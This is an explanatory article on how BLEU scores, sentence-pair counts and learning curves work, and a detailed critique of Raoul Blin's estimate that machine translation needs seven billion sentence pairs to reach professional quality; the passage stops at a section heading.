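# Estimating how much more training data machine translation needs to reach professional quality

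## What do BLEU, sentence pairs and learning curves measure?

Machine translation uses computers to translate text from one language into another. People use it to read web pages and news in languages they do not know, and human translators use it for first drafts that they then correct. Google Translate alone handles hundreds of billions of words a day, according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). Current systems learn from examples of human translation. In January 2021 the linguist Raoul Blin estimated that a system would need about seven billion translated sentences to translate as well as a professional. An estimate like this uses a curve to relate the number of training examples to a score for translation quality, and both the number and the score are cruder measures than they seem.

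### Parallel and monolingual data

Machine translation training data is counted in sentence pairs, each consisting of a sentence and its translation. A collection of sentence pairs used for training is called a parallel corpus.

Jurafsky and Martin use the pair "The green witch arrived" and "Llegó la bruja verde" to show how a system learns. Software first splits both sentences into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network's encoder turns the English tokens into lists of numbers, and its decoder produces the Spanish one token at a time. At each step, the decoder assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the English sentence and the Spanish tokens so far. In the correct translation, which the training program already has, "bruja" follows "Llegó la". If the network gave "bruja" a low probability, the program adjusts the network's internal values to raise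 it. The program then supplies "bruja" as the next input, even if the network's best guess was a different token, and goes on to "verde". After such adjustments over millions of pairs, the system can translate sentences it has never processed.

Many parallel corpora come from institutions that publish in several languages. Europarl, from the proceedings of the European Parliament, has between 400,000 and 2 million sentences for each of 21 languages. The United Nations Parallel Corpus has about 10 million sentences in six languages. ParaCrawl, extracted from the web, has 223 million sentence pairs between English and 23 other languages of the European Union.

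These sources start out as whole documents, so alignment software has to match their sentences. In *The Little Prince*, one French sentence corresponds to two in the English version that Jurafsky and Martin print, and another has no English counterpart. The software scores possible matches for similarity of meaning and keeps the best set. A cleaning step then removes pairs that are too long or too short, or so alike that one side is probably a copy of the other. The size of a corpus therefore depends partly on how strictly its makers filtered it. A pair may also hold four words or forty, so a count of seven billion pairs is only a loose measure of the quantity of text. Pairs also differ in usefulness, since a system learns little about translating recipes from its ten-millionth pair of parliamentary debate.

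Monolingual data is text in one language, without translations, and is usually much easier to find than sentence pairs. A million Spanish sentences show which sequences of words are normal in Spanish, but they don't show that "bruja" means "witch". Researchers can still use such text through back-translation, which means making sentence pairs by machine-translating monolingual text in the target language into the source language. Suppose developers want to translate Navajo into English but have only a small Navajo-English corpus. They first train a system to translate English into Navajo and run a large amount of ordinary English text through it. They then add the English sentences, paired with their machine-made Navajo translations, to the training data of the Navajo-to-English system. The English side, which that system has to learn to produce, is still human writing. Anyone who states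 a requirement in sentence pairs has to specify whether these synthetic pairs count towards it.

### How BLEU scores a translation

BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) is an automatic score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's word sequences overlap with those of one or more human translations, called reference translations. Four IBM scientists introduced it in 2002 as a cheap substitute for human evaluations that could take months, as the trade publication Slator recounts. Until recently, virtually every paper in the field reported BLEU as its main result, according to the thesis *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026).

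BLEU is calculated from n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. A unigram is a single word and a bigram is a run of two. For each n from 1 to 4, the n-gram precision, pₙ, is the share of n-grams in the system's output that also occur in the reference. An n-gram counts as matched at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, a limit called clipping. Without clipping, the output "the the the the" would have perfect unigram precision against any reference that contains "the". If the reference contains "the" twice, the clipped precision is 2/4.

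Precision on its own would favour a system that translated only the few words it was sure of. The formula therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the length c of the output and the length r of the reference:

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c < r

The fourth root of the product is the geometric mean of the four precisions.

Suppose the reference is "the committee approved the new budget on monday" and a system produces "the committee rejected the new budget on monday". This example uses only unigrams and bigrams, so a square root replaces the fourth root in the formula. Seven of the output's eight words match the reference. Five of its seven bigrams match, because the two that contain "rejected" do not. The lengths are equal, so there is no penalty, and the score is 100 × √(7/8 × 5/7), or 79.1. The table gives the same calculation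 for other outputs.

| Output | Unigrams matched | Bigrams matched | BP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the committee approved the new budget on monday | 8/8 | 7/7 | 1 | 100 |
| the committee rejected the new budget on monday | 7/8 | 5/7 | 1 | 79.1 |
| on monday the committee passed the new budget | 7/8 | 4/7 | 1 | 70.7 |
| the new budget | 3/3 | 2/2 | 0.19 | 18.9 |

The third output is a correct translation, but it loses 29 points because it has a synonym and a different word order, and it scores below a sentence that reverses the committee's decision. Rico Sennrich, then a translation researcher at the University of Edinburgh, told Slator that "even a perfect translation may get penalized by BLEU" because a text has many valid translations, while a small change that destroys the meaning may barely lower the score. Because valid translations differ, a professional's translation also scores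 below 100 when another professional's is the reference.

Full BLEU scores the paraphrase even lower, at zero, because none of its 4-grams occurs in the reference, which makes p₄ and therefore the whole product zero. This is one reason to compute BLEU over a whole test set, often thousands of sentences, by adding up the matches before dividing. Over that much text, zero counts are rare and much of the chance variation in wording averages out. The resulting score is useful for comparing two versions of one system, which is what Jurafsky and Martin consider overlap scores best suited to.

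Two BLEU scores are comparable only if they come from the same test set and references, the same language direction and the same tokenisation (the rules for splitting text into words and punctuation marks). In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) measured how much these choices matter, using the output of one online system at the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), the field's annual competition. With WMT's own tokenisation, the system scored 17.9 from English into Latvian and 36.9 from Russian into English. These two scores aren't comparable, because the sentences differ and BLEU works less well for languages with many word endings, where a different ending means a failed match. Changing only the tokenisation moved the score for the same output by about one point on average and by as much as 1.8. Adding a second reference raised the score of the system's English-Finnish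 output from 22.04 to 25.25, because each n-gram could match either one.

Post found that the widely used English-German test set from 2014 exists in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, and that many researchers did not specify which they had used. To fix this, he wrote SacreBLEU, a program that fetches the references, applies a fixed tokenisation and prints its settings. But *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that researchers were still copying scores from one another's papers without knowing how the text had been tokenised. In its own test, one common combination of preprocessing steps raised BLEU several points above the SacreBLEU figure. So if someone draws a curve through scores from different papers, part of the rise may come from differences in scoring.

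BLEU has since lost much of its standing. Jurafsky and Martin present it as an older alternative to chrF, a score based on overlapping characters, and describe newer metrics that train a model to predict human ratings. For its 2026 competition, WMT (2026) planned to have people judge all the submitted systems except obvious outliers, instead of dropping the weaker ones based on automatic scores. References were optional in the 2026 task for automatic metrics, and WMT warned that any it supplied would be machine output, either corrected by people or selected and reviewed by software. A BLEU score computed against such references would not measure overlap with an independent human translation.

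### Loss

Many studies of training data measure loss instead of BLEU. Loss is cross-entropy on unseen text, which measures how poorly a model predicts the reference translation, so lower is better. The loss at each token of the reference is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, and studies report the average over all tokens. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.05 gives 3.0. Loss can show improvements that BLEU misses, because it falls when the right word becomes more probable, even if the system still outputs a different word. Loss normally cannot reach zero, because translators word the same sentence differently. If half of all translators would write "approved" and half "passed", the best possible model gives each word a probability of 0.5, and its average loss at that point is 0.69 however much data it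 was trained on.

### Learning curves and their shapes

A learning curve plots a system's score or error against the amount of data it was trained on. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) defines it as the expected error on new examples at each training set size, averaged over many training sets of that size. A researcher with 8 million sentence pairs might train separate systems on 1, 2, 4 and 8 million of them and test all four on the same unseen sentences. Viering and Loog advise tuning each system's settings separately, because the best settings can depend strongly on the amount of data. A plot of a single system's progress during training is often called a learning curve too, but it doesn't show how performance would change with a larger or smaller training set.

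Measured points cover only the corpora that somebody has. To go further, one has to choose a formula, fit its constants to the points and extend it. Four formulas matter for what follows, where D is the number of sentence pairs, y a score such as BLEU, and L the loss:

- Linear growth, y = a + bD. Each added sentence pair raises the score by the same amount.
- Logarithmic growth, y = a + b log D. Each doubling of the data raises the score by the same amount.
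- Power law, L = aD^(−p). Each doubling of the data cuts the loss by the same proportion.
- Power law with a floor, L = aD^(−p) + c. The floor c is the loss that remains however much data is added, and each doubling cuts only the part above c by the same proportion.

A score such as BLEU approaches a ceiling, c, rather than a floor as the training data D grows, so the last formula becomes y = c − aD^(−p).

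An invented system has a BLEU score of 20 and a loss of 3.0 with 1 million sentence pairs, and a BLEU score of 22 and a loss of 2.7 with 2 million. Both formulas for BLEU pass exactly through the two scores, and both formulas for loss pass through the two losses if the floor is set at 1.5. In the table, D is in millions, and ten doublings of the first million make 1,024 million pairs.

| Shape | Fitted formula | 1 million pairs | After one doubling | After ten doublings |
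|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (BLEU) | 18 + 2D | 20 | 22 | 2,066 |
| Logarithmic (BLEU) | 20 + 2 log₂ D | 20 | 22 | 40 |
| Power law (loss) | 3.0 × D^(−0.152) | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.05 |
| Power law with floor (loss) | 1.5 × D^(−0.322) + 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.66 |

BLEU cannot exceed 100, so a score of 2,066 is impossible. The line passes 100 at 41 million pairs, and a line with a gentler slope would pass it later. The logarithm grows more slowly but also passes 100 if the data doubles often enough. Viering and Loog point out that any formula that grows without limit must eventually fail for a measure that has a limit. Either formula could still fit over a shorter range, but the choice between them matters well below 100. For a BLEU score of 40, the line gives 11 million pairs and the logarithm 1,024 million. Small errors in the scores also matter, because a doubling of the data adds only two points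 here. The 1.8 points that Post traced to tokenisation could therefore be mistaken for the effect of almost a whole doubling.

The two power laws are harder to tell apart. At 4 million pairs they predict losses of 2.43 and 2.46, a gap that variation between training sets could easily hide. Plotting both axes on logarithmic scales helps somewhat, because a pure power law then becomes a straight line and a floor makes the line bend. But the bend may show only at sizes that nobody has measured. Viering and Loog recommend holding back some of the measured points and checking whether the fitted formula predicts them, but this tests the formula only within the measured range. Beyond that range, the two laws can give completely different estimates. The pure power law reaches a loss of 1.2 at about 415 million pairs, while the law with a floor of 1.5 never reaches it.

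## How does a straight line lead to seven billion sentence pairs?

Blin (2021), in *Neural machine translation, corpus and frugality*, chose the simplest of the four formulas, linear growth, and drew his line through only two points. He was arguing against what he calls a "race for gigantism", in which companies and laboratories trained translation systems on ever larger corpora that few organisations could afford and that took a great deal of energy to process. He calculated that a person reading 16 sentences a minute, ten hours a day, every day of the year, would need about 570 years to read a billion sentence pairs. Yet the systems were still less reliable than a professional translator, so he asked how much more data they would need to become as reliable.

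### The calculation

His reasoning has six steps:

1. DeepL, a German company with a reputation for translating European languages well, has at most 1 billion sentence pairs and announces a BLEU score of 33.
2. A Google system has 2 billion pairs and scores 35 in one direction and 40 in the other.
3. An additional billion pairs therefore raises the score by 8 points "at best".
4. A professional translation scores about 80.
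5. If growth is linear, getting from 40 to 80 takes 40/8 = 5 billion more pairs.
6. With the 2 billion that Google already had, that makes 7 billion.

If D is the number of pairs in billions, the line is y = 24 + 8D.

Blin presents the result as a best case because he considers the assumption of linear growth optimistic. He adds that no one can predict the real shape of the curve "for lack of studies". He uses the seven-billion estimate to argue for small corpora. Good translations do not exist in such quantities, he says, so developers would have to add worse ones, including machine-translated web pages, and would use still more energy cleaning them up.

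An estimate of 25 billion would have supported that argument just as well. But anyone who wants to know how much data professional quality takes needs a roughly correct number, and that depends on the inputs. Blin gives no source for the score of 80, and the two points on his line also have problems.

### Where the two points come from

The figure of one billion for DeepL is the size of Linguee, the company's search engine for translated text. At its launch in 2017, DeepL said it had gathered "over a billion high-quality translated texts", according to insideHPC's *German Tech Company DeepL Launches DeepL Translator* (2017). Blin assumes that a "text" here means a sentence pair. This is plausible because, after interviewing DeepL's technology chief, Slator described Linguee as a collection of sentence pairs from the web.

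However, the score is only for English into German, and DeepL's translator covered seven languages at launch. Seven languages form 21 pairs, so an even split would give each about 48 million sentence pairs. English-German probably had more than an even share, but DeepL has not said how much, and Blin admits that nobody outside the company knows.

DeepL's score also rose, from the 31.1 it announced at launch to the 33.1 Blin found on its press page in 2020. The company credited its launch results partly to a better network architecture, so its score can change without a change in its data.

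The second point comes from *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild* (Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues, 2019), which used 25 billion sentence pairs from the web, linking English with 102 other languages. The smallest corpus had 35,000 pairs and the largest had almost 2 billion. Blin uses the larger figure. He had to read the scores off a chart because the paper does not list them by language.

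The main subject of that paper is a single model that translates between English and all the other languages. But the chart shows separate bilingual models, one for each direction, in order of corpus size. This suits Blin's purpose, since the score of a bilingual model belongs to a definite number of pairs. The multilingual model shared its capacity among all the languages and did worse on those with the most data. For the 25 largest languages, the averages were:

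| BLEU, average of the 25 largest languages | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bilingual models | 29.34 | 37.61 |
| One multilingual model | 28.03 | 33.85 |

Many of these languages have far fewer than 2 billion pairs, so the averages do not contradict Blin's reading of 35 and 40 at the top end of the chart. Blin is inconsistent about which score goes with which direction. In one passage he gives 35 for translation into English and 40 for translation out of it, and in another he gives the reverse. The averages are higher into English, so the 40 almost certainly belongs to that direction. The passage that gives 35 for translation into English also credits the chart to *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Aharoni, Johnson and Firat, 2019), but the large experiment in that paper used at most a million examples per direction.

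That undermines the comparison, because DeepL's score of 33 is for translation out of English. On the same corpora, Google's bilingual models scored 8.3 points higher when translating into English than out of it. Blin attributes a gain of 8 points to an extra billion pairs, but the change in direction alone could explain all of it.

The test sets also differ. DeepL used the WMT news test from 2014, while Arivazhagan and colleagues at Google built their own set of more than 5,000 sentences. They note that even for a single language pair, scores on WMT's development and test sets can differ by 3 to 5 points. DeepL described its training texts as high-quality, while the Google researchers described theirs as extremely noisy.

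There is also a slip in the arithmetic. From 33 to 40 is 7 points, not 8, and Blin does not explain the difference.

### How far the answer moves

Suppose the score is y₁ at 1 billion pairs and y₂ at 2 billion. The slope of the line is then y₂ − y₁ points per billion, and the line reaches 80 at

D = 2 + (80 − y₂) / (y₂ − y₁) billion pairs.

The difference between the two scores is the divisor, so when it is small, an error of a few points in either score has a large effect on the result. The table shows the results for several choices.

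| Score at 1 billion | Score at 2 billion | Points per billion | Pairs needed for 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (implied by a gain of 8) | 40 | 8 | 7.0 billion |
| 33 | 40 | 7 | 7.7 billion |
| 31.1 (DeepL at its launch) | 40 | 8.9 | 6.5 billion |
| 33 | 37 | 4 | 12.8 billion |
| 33 | 35 (out of English) | 2 | 24.5 billion |
| 44.7 (DeepL, English to French) | 40 | −4.7 | never |

Correcting the subtraction adds only 0.7 billion sentence pairs. Using Google's score for the same translation direction as DeepL's more than triples the estimate. The last row replaces DeepL's English-German score with the English-French score from the same launch announcement. The line then slopes downwards, which would imply that more data makes translation worse. That is implausible, but the French score is no less suitable for the comparison than the German one.

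The corpus sizes are just as uncertain. If DeepL had used 100 million English-German pairs instead of a billion, the rise from 33 to 40 would have taken 1.9 billion pairs, and the line would reach 80 at 12.9 billion.

Even with perfect inputs, the line is unreliable away from its two points. It passes BLEU's maximum of 100 at 9.5 billion pairs. With no data, it gives a score of 24, although a system that has never processed a translation cannot translate.

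Measured scores for small corpora show how badly the line fits there. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018) includes German-English systems with three sizes of corpus, tested on the same news text:

| Sentence pairs | Measured BLEU | Blin's line |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 13.5 | 24.0 |
| 640,000 | 24.3 | 24.0 |
| 5.2 million | 28.3 | 24.0 |

The curve flattens too much for a straight line to fit it. Between the first two sizes, the score rose by about 19 points per million pairs. Between the second and third, it rose by about 0.9 points per million. Blin's slope is 0.008 points per million.

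Blin's assumption of a straight line is optimistic because, if the curve keeps flattening, each new billion pairs adds less than the one before and 7 billion is too low. He uses the line only above 2 billion pairs, and a short enough stretch of any smooth curve is nearly straight. But the stretch from 2 to 7 billion is five times as long as the one that gave him the slope, so it may not be short enough.

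*Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* also allows a fairer comparison with DeepL, using the same test set and translation direction. From English into German, a system trained on 5.2 million pairs scored 30.9, and the paper gives DeepL's score as 33.3. The slope of a line through these points depends on how many pairs DeepL trained on, which is unknown. If it used its full billion, the line rises by 2.4 points per billion pairs and reaches 80 at about 20 billion. If it used 100 million, the line reaches 80 at 1.9 billion, about a tenth as many.

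The same researchers then added 226 million German sentences through back-translation and scored 35.0. They overtook DeepL without any more human translations, so the score depends on more than the number of human-made pairs.

### An estimate from what translators hear and read

Blin bases his own proposal on human translators, because only they already translate at a professional level. He suggests that a corpus needs no more sentences than a translator has heard or read by the end of training. He counts these sentences much as Roger Moore did for speech recognition.

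An adult reads about 250 words a minute, or roughly 16 sentences of 15 words each. Blin applies this rate to every waking hour from birth except two silent hours a day. An infant who sleeps 16 hours has 6 hours left, or 6 × 60 × 16 = 5,760 sentences a day. From the age of 14 the figure is 13,440. By 23, when a translator can start work after five years of university, the total is about 95 million sentences. If half of them were translations of the other half, that would be 47.5 million sentence pairs.

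Of course nobody grows up hearing every sentence in two languages, and Blin calls this version unrealistic. His second version follows a French speaker who takes up Japanese at university. Until 18, all the sentences are French. For the next five years, a quarter of the time goes to French, a quarter to Japanese and half to matching sentences in the two languages. The result is 75.5 million native-language sentences, about 6 million foreign ones and 6 million pairs. (The native total is about a million too low, because the table enters 1.1 million instead of 2.1 million for the first year.)

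In his abstract, Blin assigns the 75 million sentences to the source language. But as he says, professionals usually translate into their native language, so the large corpus should be in the target language. Developers would need to get this right because back-translation starts from target-language text.

The most obvious weakness is that Blin's schedule uses adult reading speed from infancy. For *Mapping the Early Language Environment Using All-Day Recordings and Automated Analysis*, Gilkerson and Richards (2017) collected 3,213 twelve-hour recordings of children aged 2 to 48 months. From this work, *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) estimates that children hear about 13,000 words a day, or 19 million in the first four years. Blin's schedule gives 158 million words for the same period, eight times as many.

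*A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) gives a higher estimate of what children hear, with a soft upper limit of a million words a month for an American child. That makes 48 million words in four years, still less than a third of Blin's number.

The recordings miss some language. The software counts adult speech near the child and leaves out television, as *The home language environment and early language ability in rural Southwestern China* explains. It also leaves out speech from other children, which made up about 10% of what North American children heard in one study and half of what Mayan children heard (Bulgarelli, 2026, *Beyond adult speech*). Including other children's speech would at most double the count.

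However, Blin counts sentences rather than words, which makes his error smaller than it looks. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* found an average of 15.1 tokens per sentence in written text, which supports his figure of 15 for reading, but only 4.5 in speech addressed to children. At that length, 19 million words make about 4.2 million sentences, so Blin's 10.5 million for the first four years is too high by a factor of 2.5 instead of eight. But a translation corpus with the same number of sentences would contain over three times as much text, because its sentences are much longer.

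There is less direct evidence for later childhood. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), on a competition to train language models with child-sized amounts of text, puts exposure at 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. Blin's schedule gives 620 million by that age. The BabyLM range extends rates from early childhood and doesn't separately account for reading, which could add many more words for a keen reader.

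*How Many Words Do We Know?* (Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues, 2016) estimates how many words a 20-year-old would have met in three extreme cases. Someone whose language all came from conversation would have met 234 million words, and a constant viewer of the main BBC channel 545 million. Someone who read for 16 hours a day at 300 words a minute would have met 2.1 billion. Blin's imaginary translator reaches 1.2 billion by that age, which is about five times the figure for conversation and possible only for someone who has spent most of their life reading.

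These overcounts do little harm to Blin's argument, because he wants a maximum. If translators hear and read less than he estimates, people need even less text than he says. His count of sentence pairs is more doubtful. Six million pairs in five years means studying 3,360 a day, weekends included, at the reading speed of a fluent adult, which a student who has just started Japanese cannot do. Professionals must therefore learn to translate from far fewer sentence pairs and get the rest of their ability from elsewhere.

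Much of what people use to understand language comes from outside it. Parents point at things, look at them with the child and talk about what both can see. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) notes this in arguing that words from television may count for less than words in conversation. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) cites evidence that children learn concrete nouns more easily than abstract ones. A translator also knows how kitchens, contracts and illnesses work, which helps them choose between possible meanings of a sentence. A system that learns only from text has to learn all of this there.

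Blin concedes that he has left such knowledge out and that his comparison therefore underestimates what translators use. He answers that humans also consume far less energy than machines, so a small corpus should still be enough. This does not follow. The energy comparison shows that people learn with little energy, but a translation system still lacks the knowledge that its 6 million pairs leave out.

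The 2018 back-translation experiment comes close to a direct test. Its system had 5.2 million sentence pairs, slightly fewer than Blin's 6 million, and 226 million sentences in the target language, three times his 75.5 million. It lacked only the separate source-language corpus of 6 million sentences. A combination of six such models came first in the human evaluation of English-German systems at WMT 2018, but the single system scored only 35.0, less than half of the 80 that Blin expects from a professional. Blin says he did not aim to provide a technique for using small corpora, and with the techniques of the time, systems trained on a corpus of human size remained far below his target.

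## Is 80 BLEU the score of a professional translator?

At 2 billion sentence pairs, the score is still only half of Blin's target of 80 BLEU, so his estimate that 5 billion more pairs are needed depends as much on that target as on the slope of his line. Researchers have measured human BLEU scores by scoring one person's translation against another's, and no professional in these tests came close to 80.

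### What human translators score

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced the metric in *BLEU* (2002), where they scored human and machine English translations of about 500 sentences from Chinese news stories. A native English speaker's translation scored 25.7 against two references and 34.7 against four. A translator who was a native speaker of neither Chinese nor English scored 19.3 against two references, and the best of three commercial systems scored 9.3.

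In 2002, people were far ahead of machines, but later tests had different results. For *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), ten translators each translated 500 sentences from WMT's 2014 test sets. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) compared the two human translations of a 2019 test set, and *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) did the same for 2021.

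| Test set | Direction | References | Human BLEU | Machine BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 2002 | Chinese to English | 2 | 25.7 | 9.3 |
| WMT 2014 | English to German | 1 | 34.0 | 33.1 (DeepL) |
| WMT 2014 | English to French | 1 | 44.8 | 41.6 |
| WMT 2019 | German to English | 1 | 21.9 | 35.9 |
| WMT 2021 | English to German | 1 | 31.5 | 34.3 |
| WMT 2021 | German to English | 1 | 29.5 | 33.1 |

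The second row matters most for Blin, because it has the same test set and translation direction as the DeepL score he starts from. The 0.9-point gap between DeepL and the human translation means little, because DeepL's 33.1 covers the full set, the human figure covers only a sample, and the tokenisation may differ. The back-translation system scored 35.0 on the full set, which was already above the human figure.

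Good translations overlap so little because BLEU requires whole runs of words to match. As a rough model, suppose that two translators keep the same word order and pick the same word with probability q at each position, independently of the other positions. A run of n words then matches with probability qⁿ, and the geometric mean of the four precisions gives

BLEU = 100 × (q × q² × q³ × q⁴)^(1/4) = 100 × q^2.5

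Translators who agree on 80% of their words would score only 57 BLEU against each other. A score of 34 corresponds to 65% agreement, and a score of 80 to 91%.

Real translators also vary the structure of a sentence. Papineni and colleagues give three professional translations of a Chinese sentence about the army's duty to obey the Party. One translator wrote "heed Party commands" and another "under the command of the Party". The first and third versions have 16 words each and share seven of them, but the only two-word sequence they share is "it is". No two of the three versions share a four-word sequence, so each would score zero BLEU against either of the others.

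A machine can match a reference translation more closely than a human does without translating better. Suppose 60% of translators would write "approved" and 40% "passed". A system that always writes "approved" matches a randomly chosen translator 60% of the time, while a second randomly chosen translator matches the first only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* found a similar tendency in real systems, where the usual search method for choosing an output overuses common words and underuses rare ones.

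Toral's results show that a higher BLEU score doesn't always mean a better translation. Measured against the official reference, the machine's English scored 35.9 and the other human translation scored 21.9. Two translators then ranked all three versions of 317 sentences. Both preferred the other human translation to the machine's, by 46% to 34% and 57% to 35%, with the rest ties. They also preferred it to the reference.

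### Where higher figures come from

Apart from the 80 itself, the highest BLEU score in Blin's paper is 67, which appears in a footnote. DeepL translated 140 sentences of an early version of the paper from French into English, and a professional corrected the result. The score compares the translation before and after correction. Blin doesn't say that he based his target on it, but it could make 80 look reasonable.

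The corrector, however, started from DeepL's wording. Every sentence that needed no change was a perfect match, so the score measures how much the corrector changed. For example, if a corrector changes "rejected" to "approved" in the machine output "the committee rejected the new budget on monday", the output scores 59.5 in full BLEU against the corrected sentence. It scores zero against an independent translation, "on monday the committee passed the new budget". With corrected drafts as references, a draft that needs no correction scores 100, and DeepL starts at 67 instead of 33. Blin's calculation needs to use the same kind of reference for its target and its starting point.

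Erwin La Cruz reported a still higher threshold after testing whether BLEU could help mark interpreting exams. His article for the Chartered Institute of Linguists describes 44 students, working in 18 languages, who each interpreted two medical dialogues. Professional interpreters noted omissions, additions and distortions on a copy of the original script and separately decided whether the student passed. La Cruz calculated BLEU from the annotated scripts and found that a pass needed about 0.86, or 86 on the usual scale.

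But the assessors did not mark synonyms, changes of word order or short paraphrases as errors. A student who said "I have a lot of pain" for "I am very sore" was not penalized, although the two sentences share only the word "I". The score therefore ignores most of the legitimate variation that keeps independent translators' BLEU scores at 20 to 45, and measures how much of the script the student rendered correctly.

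Even on these terms, 0.86 did not guarantee a pass. The same assessors marked output from Google and Microsoft in five languages without knowing that it came from machines. They passed only the Spanish, and they failed one Microsoft translation that scored 0.98. La Cruz also gives an example of how little BLEU depends on the seriousness of an error. A sentence in which a system mistranslated an operation on the shoulder joint as a "vasectomy" scored 0.60, while a correct paraphrase about rebuilding the shoulder scored 0.46.

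Extra references can also raise a score to about 80. The English-French system in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* scored 41.6 against one reference and 81.5 against ten. DeepL's score of 33 used a single reference.

Like Blin, the forecasting site Metaculus chose a round number without giving a source. In a 2017 question about English-French translation, it put professional quality at 50 BLEU, which is much closer than Blin's figure to the 44.8 that translators scored against one another in this direction.

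### The estimate with other targets

Blin's line rises by 8 BLEU points per billion pairs and reaches 40 at 2 billion, so reaching a target of T would take (T − 40)/8 billion more pairs. Raising the target by one point adds 125 million pairs to the estimate.

| Target | Origin | Additional pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 | Interpreting exams | 5.75 billion | 7.75 billion |
| 80 | Blin's assumption | 5 billion | 7 billion |
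| 67 | Corrected DeepL draft | 3.4 billion | 5.4 billion |
| 50 | Metaculus | 1.25 billion | 3.25 billion |
| 44.8 | Translators, English to French | 0.6 billion | 2.6 billion |
| 40 | Google's existing score | none | 2 billion |
| 34.0 | Translators, English to German | none | 1.25 billion |
| 21.9 | Translators, German to English | none | less than zero |

The last row is impossible because the line starts at 24, already above the score of the professional whom Toral's translators liked best.

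The lower rows don't show that 2 billion pairs are enough, because the human scores come from different test sets than Google's 40. More importantly, a system that reaches the human score may still translate much worse. In the 2021 English-German test, the machine scored 2.8 BLEU points higher than the human translator, but professional annotators gave its output five times as many error points. So replacing 80 with a measured human score corrects Blin's assumption but doesn't give a usable target.

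### BLEU among strong systems

BLEU can distinguish poor systems from good ones, but it is less reliable at ranking good ones. The back-translation system that won the human evaluation at WMT 2018 came sixth by BLEU. *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* (2019) reports that the system people ranked first the following year came eighth by BLEU.

*BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) traced much of the problem to the references. Translators tend to follow the source sentence phrase by phrase, which produces a recognisable style called translationese. A system that does the same matches the references on many stock phrases. The four-token sequence that the best English-German system of 2019 most often matched was the German for ", he said.", with 28 matches.

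They asked linguists to rewrite the references as differently as possible without changing the meaning. The best system's score fell from 43.6 to 15.1, though its output was the same. However, BLEU's ranking of the systems matched human ratings more closely. The seven systems that people rated highest form 21 pairs. With the original references, BLEU ordered 12 pairs as the human ratings did and 8 the opposite way, with one tie. With the rewritten references, it ordered 19 as the human ratings did and none the opposite way, with two ties.

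In a second experiment, Freitag and colleagues compared a system trained only on sentence pairs with one that also used back-translated monolingual data. The added data raised the human rating from 84.5 to 87.8 on a scale of 0 to 100, but lowered BLEU with the original references from 39.4 to 37.9. A learning curve plotted from these BLEU scores would wrongly suggest that the added data made the translations worse.

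Human ratings can also be wrong. WMT relied partly on crowd workers, who often accept subtle errors that a translator would catch. In a 2020 re-evaluation by Mathur and colleagues, professional translators judged some of the WMT systems again, and their rankings agreed better with the automatic scores. So some of BLEU's apparent failures may have been the raters' mistakes. This objection doesn't apply to the 2021 test, because its annotators were professional translators.

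### Error annotation and learned metrics

Those annotators used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework in which people mark individual errors instead of giving an overall impression. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) adapted it for machine translation. An annotator reads each segment (usually a sentence) in the context of its document, highlights up to five errors, and gives each a category and a severity. A major error adds 5 points, a minor one 1 point and a minor punctuation error 0.1. A segment too garbled to analyse gets 25. The points are averaged over the segment's annotators, and a lower score is better.

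The study applied this to ten translations in each of two directions from WMT 2020. Six professionals worked on each direction, with three of them annotating every segment:

| Translation | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 0.75 | 3.43 |
| Second human | 0.91 | 3.62 |
| Third human | 1.41 | – |
| Best machine | 2.02 | 5.03 |

All the human translations came out ahead of all the machines. WMT's own raters had put a human translation last in each direction.

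Error annotation is slow and expensive, so researchers also use learned metrics, which are models trained to predict human ratings. COMET-22, for example, converts the source, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculates a score from these, so using a synonym for a word in the reference need not lower the score. Other learned metrics use only the source and the translation, and some recent ones are large language models prompted to find and grade errors.

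WMT's 2022 report on metrics, cited in *HydraQE* (2026), includes the advice "Stop using BLEU" in its title. The 2025 results were more mixed. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) compared 48 automatic evaluation methods over 16 language pairs. Large language models were best at deciding which of two systems was better overall. For individual segments, the three leading metrics, including chrF, were older ones that compare the output with a reference and are not trained on human ratings. Lavie and colleagues call this surprising and do not yet have a full explanation. The segment result is a reason to keep using references, but it does little to support a BLEU target, which concerns whole systems.

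The title of WMT's October 2026 report on automatic evaluation, listed in *Hy-MT3* (2026), describes compact open models as "competitive quality evaluators". In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues likewise found that language models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could outperform older learned metrics at ranking translation systems. These models also list errors in MQM form, without needing a reference translation.

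### Why the newer measures are harder to project

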